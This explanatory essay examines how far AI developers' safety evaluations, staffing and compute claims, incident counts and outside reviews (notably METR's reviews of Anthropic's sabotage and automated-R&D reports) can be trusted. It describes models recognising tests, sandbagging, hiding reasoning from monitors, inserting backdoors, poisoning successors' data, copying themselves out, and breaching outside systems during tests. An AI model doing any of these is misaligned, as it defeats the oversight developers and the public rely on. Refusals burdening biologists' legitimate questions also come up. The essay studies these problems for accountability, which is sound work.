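Testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker could gain by getting round them, while testing it with them shows how well they work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a case study published by the research group FAR.AI, explains why readers need both results by comparing four models that are now old.

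The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

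| Model | Score on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A developer who tested only without safeguards would think GPT-4o and o1 were equally dangerous and miss that GPT-4o complied several times as often. Testing only with safeguards would make o1 look as dangerous as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although someone who broke through o1's safeguards would probably gain more.

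The figures are rough. If a model complied with 5 of the 39 requests (13%), the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 27%. That range includes 20%, the limit for acceptable compliance in FAR.AI's example. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the study, describes this limit as arbitrary. The argument for reporting both kinds of test doesn't depend on these numbers, though.

At the time, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for help with weapons but had not reported how often it refused, and Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Such tests can understate a model's abilities because refusals look like a lack of ability.

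### Faulty graders and answer keys

AI models now grade many safety tests, because people can't read thousands of conversations. Anthropic warns that these graders may favour long answers or models from their own developer, and may miss harmful information. For example, a grader may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though harmful instructions follow.

Graders also raise false alarms. In AISI's sabotage tests, an AI grader flagged some of the models' work as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and found that every case in the sample was a false alarm. If AISI had published the grader's count without this check, it would have reported sabotage it could not confirm.

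False alarms matter most when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and the grader correctly flags nine of these but also wrongly flags about 20 (2%) of the other 990. The measured failure rate would be 2.9% instead of 1%, and about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. A grader that raised no false alarms but missed half the real failures would give a rate of 0.5%.

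Errors in the answer key can also distort a score. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that knows every answer will score only about 90% and never reach a warning threshold of 95%.

Developers correct some of their scoring errors. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on one capability benchmark from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection system found three more instances of cheating. Readers learned of the change only because Anthropic had kept looking for cheating after publication and recorded the correction in its changelog.

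### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves during the test as it would in real use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises tests could behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. It could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

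Researchers often measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. In AISI's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the pre-release Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. But when AISI asked the models directly which conversations were tests, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the sabotage scenarios. A model that mentions tests less often may therefore recognise them just as well.

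Checks for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests, have a similar weakness. Anthropic looked for signs of it in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi objects that this check relied on the model revealing its sandbagging in its visible reasoning.

More realistic tests help somewhat. AISI copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran ordinary coding tasks there. The best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real use did. This may be hard to avoid, since a model could reasonably treat being put in charge of such sensitive work as a possible sign of a test.

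### Selective reporting

Developers can also mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to publish. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model that are all equally safe, tests each once, and publishes the best score. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will on average be 1.16 standard errors above the true value:

1.16 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points.

If the true score is 90%, the developer will publish about 92.3% on average. Epoch AI's comparison would usually not detect a bias of this size. The developer could avoid the bias by publishing the average of all five scores, or by testing the chosen version again and publishing only the new result.

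The choice of tests also matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence supports, and that Anthropic said too little about a decline in the model's resistance to attacks during computer use. Anthropic did disclose the decline. It also reported that Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other viewpoints through the API less often than Sonnet 5, which had a rate of 45.7%.

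Anthropic recommends that developers define what they want to measure before they test it. Outsiders can verify that a developer did so if it preregistered the test by publishing the plan in advance. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection.

Even when a developer publishes every test it ran, outsiders may be unable to interpret many of the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks, which are automatically graded question sets, were the only biological risk tests whose results Epoch could clearly interpret. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The other tests may be more realistic, so a developer that relied only on benchmarks would be easier to check but might learn less about the danger.

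### No failures in 300 trials

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, its chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A developer that sees no failures in 300 trials can say, with 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million similar conversations would produce 10,000 failures. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so a developer would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

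The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The developer then effectively has only 30 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Running more benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, note that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and their results correlate strongly, so passing five may be little better than passing one.

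The calculation also applies only to the kind of request tested. Testing a model with three hundred polite requests provides almost no evidence of how it would respond to an expert who spends several hours looking for a jailbreak.

### Errors towards caution

A developer's rating can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as High capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. If an outside tester later finds that such a model falls below the threshold, this doesn't show that OpenAI misreported anything, because the company was taking a precaution and had not claimed to have measured the capability.

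A cautious rule will produce false alarms by design. If a developer adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold, four in five of the models that only just qualify will not have reached it, even if the developer's estimates are perfect. The rule is sensible if missing a danger would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. The burden of those safeguards falls mainly on legitimate users, such as biologists whose harmless questions the model refuses.

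Precautionary ratings can also confuse readers. Suppose a developer rates one model High as a precaution and its successor High because tests clearly showed the ability. The published level stays the same even though the evidence of danger has become much stronger. The developer could prevent this confusion by stating, next to each rating, whether it had measured the ability or only failed to rule it out.

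## How far can a developer's figures about its own organisation be trusted?

Outsiders can't count a developer's safety staff, inspect its computing budget, or search its logs for incidents, so they depend on what the company publishes, what employees tell journalists, and estimates from public sources.

### Safety staff

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI developers how many people they employ on safety. They declined to say, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to work it out. The firm identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, republished by Mint). Together the four companies have more than 11,000 employees, so this is at most 3.4% of their staff.

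Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. This method misses anyone who doesn't describe their job online. It can also overcount, because Glass.ai included participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Many bug bounty participants are presumably not employees, so they shouldn't be counted in either the 373 or the 11,000.

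OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", so Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff was a serious underestimate.

This is a reasonable objection. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 100 work only on safety and another 600 spend a tenth of their time on it. The company could truthfully report that 3.3% of its staff work full time on safety, that 5.3% of its total working time goes to safety, or that 23% of its staff work on safety. But this is also a reason to publish a figure along with its definition, and Anthropic could have published all three kinds of figure.

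A narrow definition gives much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts only technical safety researchers, puts OpenAI at 15 full-time equivalents and Google DeepMind at 30. The OpenAI figure is hard to reconcile with reports that its superalignment team alone had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in May 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies, tried to avoid the problem by supplying a definition. It asked each company for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety research teams, with each person counted once, under their main team. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects but no staff numbers, and Anthropic named several teams and linked to their websites.

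Labels can also mislead. Tech Brew reports that when The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Yet in the survey, OpenAI listed a subteam or project on scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own goals. The representative may not have recognised the journalists' term.

Even an accurate headcount would be a rough measure of how much safety work gets done. According to Olson, a core team of about a dozen people, in a company of around 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. She uses this to argue that companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian projects, but it also shows how much a small team can do with company support. Readers would therefore need to know what resources safety staff have, as well as how many there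 are and how many are new to the work.

### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips called GPUs, that researchers need to train models and run experiments on them.

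The promise left several things undefined:

- **The base.** "Secured to date" fixes the amount at July 2023, so the pledge didn't grow with the company. It may or may not have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.
- **The schedule.** One person familiar with the superalignment team told Fortune that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.
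- **The recipient.** OpenAI called the superalignment team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, so compute used elsewhere in the company might count.

Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

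*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker report in which four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it had received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this came from the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who reportedly told him that the compute commitment had never been realistic.

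The estimate and the pledge use different bases, because the 1% to 2% is a share of all the company's compute and the 20% is a share of what it had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total had since doubled, the team would have had 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount, less than the 5% a year that an equal split over four years would require. Even at 2% of the total, the team would have reached 5% only if the company's compute had grown to two and a half times its July 2023 level.

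OpenAI could still have met the pledge by giving most of the compute in the fourth year, or by counting other teams' work. No published figure rules this out, but Murati's reported remark makes such a plan unlikely. Most of the sources were anonymous, in Fortune's case because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The two groups of sources may also overlap, and members of one team can't see everything a company spends on alignment. The evidence is therefore strong that the superalignment team didn't get what its members expected, but weaker on how much OpenAI as a whole spent on alignment.

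The pledge was useful to OpenAI even without the compute. Leike told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who care about safety may join or stay at a company because of such a promise, but they can't check whether the company has kept it until they work there.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI published another figure of about 20% in August 2026, for the extra compute that its new safety monitoring requires. This figure is unrelated to the old pledge, because the monitoring covers today's models and the pledge was for research on controlling much more intelligent ones. An overhead of 20% is also smaller than a 20% share of the total. If a task needs 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses 20 of 120 units, or about 17%.

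### Incidents

A company knows how many people it employs and how many chips it owns, but it may not know how many safety incidents it has had. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found the breaches, which dated back to April, by reviewing its records. If it had published an incident count in June, the figure would have been wrong even if everyone involved was honest.

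OpenAI also found a problem late. It has long warned against grading a model's chain of thought during training, because the model could learn to hide its real reasoning. In May 2026 it reported that it had accidentally done some of this grading with models it had already released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the grading had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor. Before the company discovered the fault, anyone there who said it avoided such grading would have been sincere but mistaken.

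An incident report should give the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, and when the company told the people affected. A long gap before discovery suggests weak monitoring. A long gap between discovery and disclosure may mean that the company was reluctant to tell anyone, or that it needed time to find out what had happened. Penalties for late reports can shorten only the second gap, and may discourage a company from searching its old records.

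Companies also keep some discretion over whom they tell about risky models. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a written policy requiring them to notify outside authorities if a model proved too risky to release under their own framework. Google DeepMind replied that it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments where this would make frontier AI safer. This wording lets the company decide what is relevant and when sharing it would help.

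### Why a low count can be a bad sign

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many it has and how many of them it finds. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and finds 8, while another has 30 and finds 6. The second developer will report fewer incidents despite having three times as many.

Better monitoring can make a company look worse. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI system now reviews the work of all its standard internal coding agents, including their chains of thought, and raises an alert when an agent may have acted against the user's intentions. OpenAI's incident count could rise after it introduced this system even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

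Public totals have the same weakness. Secure Privacy, a company blog that summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, gives 233 documented AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. But more organisations were using AI in 2025, and journalists may have been paying more attention to its failures. If AI use grew by more than 55%, there were fewer documented incidents per use.

Research on workplace injuries shows how large the gap between real and reported incidents can be. The official US survey of workplace injuries relies on employers' records. In 2006, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared it with other sources in Michigan, such as workers' compensation claims, and found that it had missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Their estimate rose to as much as 68% when they allowed for cases missing from all the sources.

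The gap also varies between employers. A 2008 study by Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti found that construction companies with a poor safety climate failed to report 81% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47% at those with a good one. Ranking these companies by their official injury rates would therefore have favoured those with a poor safety climate.

AI developers have one advantage over construction companies. A model's actions can leave a detailed log even if nobody reports them, while an injury that a worker hides may leave no trace. In July, Anthropic could find breaches from April because it had kept its records. But someone has to search the logs, and an engineer who expects an incident to delay a release has a reason not to search them thoroughly.

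### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

Rosenman and colleagues got their higher figure by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. The biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch another batch. If half the marked fish turn up in the second batch, they infer that this batch contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

A developer could use the same method by having two teams search separately for incidents in the same period. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents and the other finds 15, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all incidents. If its 15 are half of the total, the total is 30:

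20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different incidents, so about five remain undiscovered.

With such small numbers the estimate is rough. A standard 95% interval (using Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples) runs up to about 36, so the teams could have missed anything from none to 11. The calculation also relies on several assumptions:

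- **Both teams search the same set of incidents.** They need to cover the same period and agree on what an incident is.
- **The searches are independent.** If one team tips off the other, or both start from the same list of alerts, they will share more incidents and the estimate will be too low.
- **All incidents are about equally easy to find.** If obvious ones appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither, the estimate will again be too low.
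- **The teams match incidents correctly.** If they wrongly treat two of the shared incidents as different, the overlap falls from 10 to eight and the estimate rises to 37.5.

The third assumption is the least realistic for AI. If an agent acted in a system that kept no logs, neither team could find the incident by reading logs. If there were 20 such incidents on top of the 30, the method would still give an estimate of 30. It helps if the teams use different methods, for example if one reads logs while the other interviews staff and asks outside organisations about unexplained activity. The assumptions usually fail in ways that make the estimate too low, so a developer should treat 30 as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

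The overlap is useful even to a reader who distrusts the exact estimate. If each team had found 15 incidents and only two were on both lists, both searches would clearly have missed many incidents.

### What the AI Safety Index can check

Public scorecards are meant to make companies' scattered claims easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. The evidence comes from public documents, news reports, outside safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven experts grade it, each only in the areas they know. The table compares the latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

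| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | No |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | No |
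| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | No |

The five companies that answered the survey got the five highest scores. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, but answering also helps their scores directly, because it gives the experts more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered in the past but did not in 2026, and its score fell by almost half. The institute admits it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

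The survey brought out new information. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety evaluations and its release, and had not mentioned them in the model card summary. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their work only after it had made the model widely available to its own staff. Both answers are fairly credible because they don't flatter the companies. Google DeepMind's claim that it has fully implemented its safety framework is much weaker evidence, because it flatters the company and the institute can't check it. The institute states that it must assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

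Small differences in the scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. If four experts grade each area, the overall score falls by about 0.01 when one expert lowers one grade by one step, say from a B to a B−, so three such changes would produce that drop. The institute also added two indicators and one expert between the two editions. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. A score of 2.3 could mean that all of them gave a C+, or that half gave a B+ and half a D+.

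Large differences are more informative. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, and no plausible disagreement over one indicator would close that gap. But a high grade mainly means that a company has published sensible policies and evidence that experts found convincing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The scores don't certify staff either, since none of the 37 indicators directly measures the competence of the people who test models or approve releases.

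Some indicators also reflect a view about policy. For example, the index records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could run excellent safety tests and still reject that call.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index can check

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has the narrower aim of measuring how much developers disclose, and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A developer can in principle earn credit for clearly describing a bad practice, and will score badly if its practices are good but secret. The index is therefore useful for finding which claims an outsider could begin to check, but a high score doesn't mean the claims are true.

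*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the index's latest edition, discloses that team member Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised all the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

Olson cites a Stanford study as a sign that AI companies have become more opaque. The study's average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40, according to Secure Privacy's summary. Some companies probably do disclose less than before. Secure Privacy reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training time for several of their largest models. But part of the fall may be due to changes in the study, because Stanford also made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

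Adding new companies can change an average a great deal. If nine companies had stayed at 58 and four new ones had scored 20, the average would have fallen to about 46 without any company becoming more secretive. In the previous edition, the eight returning developers all improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one. To find out how much of the latest fall is real, a reader would have to compare the same companies on the indicators that Stanford didn't change.

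## What did outside reviewers find when they checked developers' risk reports?

The AI Safety Index's experts have to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. METR has been able to test that assumption at Anthropic, which let it read risk reports alongside some of the private evidence behind them. METR published one such review in October 2025 and three more in 2026. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it model access and free tokens (the units of text by which they bill AI use).

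A reviewer can confirm a report's conclusion while also criticizing its reasoning and correcting a figure in it, since a company may reach the right conclusion through a weak argument.

### The pilot sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. Sabotage here means harmful action a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

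It considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code, poisoning its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company's systems. Three general claims counted against all nine: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

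For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions that the review depended on. It then asked follow-up questions, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

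METR agreed that the risk was low and that each of the nine routes added little to it. It only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. A model might conceal a misaligned goal without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so a clean transcript is weaker evidence than it seems. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but that reason gets weaker as models improve. METR also saw almost no value in Anthropic's argument that the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks was a sign it couldn't carry out complex plans, saying that the two have little to do with each other.

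Anthropic responded mainly by revising its drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. The final report was therefore better than Anthropic's first draft, and METR's agreement applies to the final report.

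METR also found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. They were small and mostly covered technical details, such as how the company filters training data. The only ones that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of evidence it had shared on these points.

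### The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic again argued that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted report and other private materials. It also had its own evidence, including preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations (METR, 2026).

In its March review, METR agreed with the conclusion but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic tests the model for misbehaviour, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and so suspected there was more.

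METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. No developer has this evidence on the day it releases a model. Weeks of public use are also more likely to expose frequent failures than rare or well-hidden ones, and they reveal little about what a model might do inside the company that built it.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR published a separate review of each version. METR recommended that readers use the first review, which covers the original report. Publishing both reviews was an improvement on the pilot, where readers could learn how many issues had been removed but could not compare two complete reviews.

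### The February 2026 section on automated research

METR's third review, published in May, was much more critical. In a section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Part of the problem was the survey of 16 employees, including the missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, even though AI could make research much faster long before then. If every researcher at a company worked twice as fast with AI, the company would still need all of them, but it might reach dangerous capabilities in half the time and have half as long to prepare safeguards.

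METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR accepted it because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic's report therefore reached the right conclusion without giving readers good reason to believe it.

METR recommended better surveys and more leading indicators, measures that change early enough to give warning. As with the sabotage report, it reviewed both the original version and the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Within six months, METR's next review focused mainly on partial acceleration.

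### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for security specialists, counts four threat models, none with a risk above "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a separate project inside the company.

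The section concerned a threshold for how much AI accelerates Anthropic's work. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. A finding that the threshold has not yet been reached therefore also affects how soon the company must have these protections ready.

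*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which gave different impressions of how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

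The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Readers needed to know that Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company should ideally cross while the risk is still low. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,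 research group says*.

The review assessed the models Anthropic had in July but appeared about 16 weeks later, almost 12 weeks after the report. If Anthropic was really moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it once would have in 32. Even an accurate review of July's models would then be a correspondingly weaker guide to the ones Anthropic had by November.

Anthropic changed its position a few days later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, tracks the wording in the documents for the company's planned share sale. Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then on 10 November that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it wrote that this model had not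 met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic did not concede in either statement that METR was right about July.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November, METR also published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people.

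METR's reviewers had access to far more than a risk report. Their list of what they received, quoted by thezvi, included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR also met often with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring acceleration.

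The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered the private evidence and concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

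The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data and method. Across METR's alternative analyses it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also warned the result might hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" ones.

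Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the estimate could also prove too low if Anthropic automates more research tasks and progress speeds up further. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. This makes wishful or alarmist thinking a less likely explanation for the result, although most of the evidence still came from the company under review.

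### Why METR's figure was 1.9 and Anthropic's was 1.7

Anthropic had recently published its own estimate, 1.7, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three recent ones: Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and Model 4 in September or October.

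New models can raise the estimate. Suppose a company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year. Nine months after progress speeds up, its best model is 12.75 points above the starting point, a rate of 17 points a year, or 1.7 times the old one. Three months later, an unreleased model is 19 points above the starting point, so the average rate for the year is 1.9 times the old one. But the last 6.25 points took only three months, a rate of 25 points a year, so a small rise in the average can hide a large recent change.

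A steeper slope can also be due to chance, because a few unusually good scores at the end of a series strongly affect it. The figure of 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval, so METR updated Anthropic's estimate without refuting it. The update still matters to readers. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at the first Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace.

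### Was the acceleration due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

This share matters if Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. Going from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is

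0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.72 times the old one, which is short of a doubling. At the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.44, which is well past it. The published numbers therefore fit METR's word "plausible" better than a firm yes or no. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

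### What Anthropic removed

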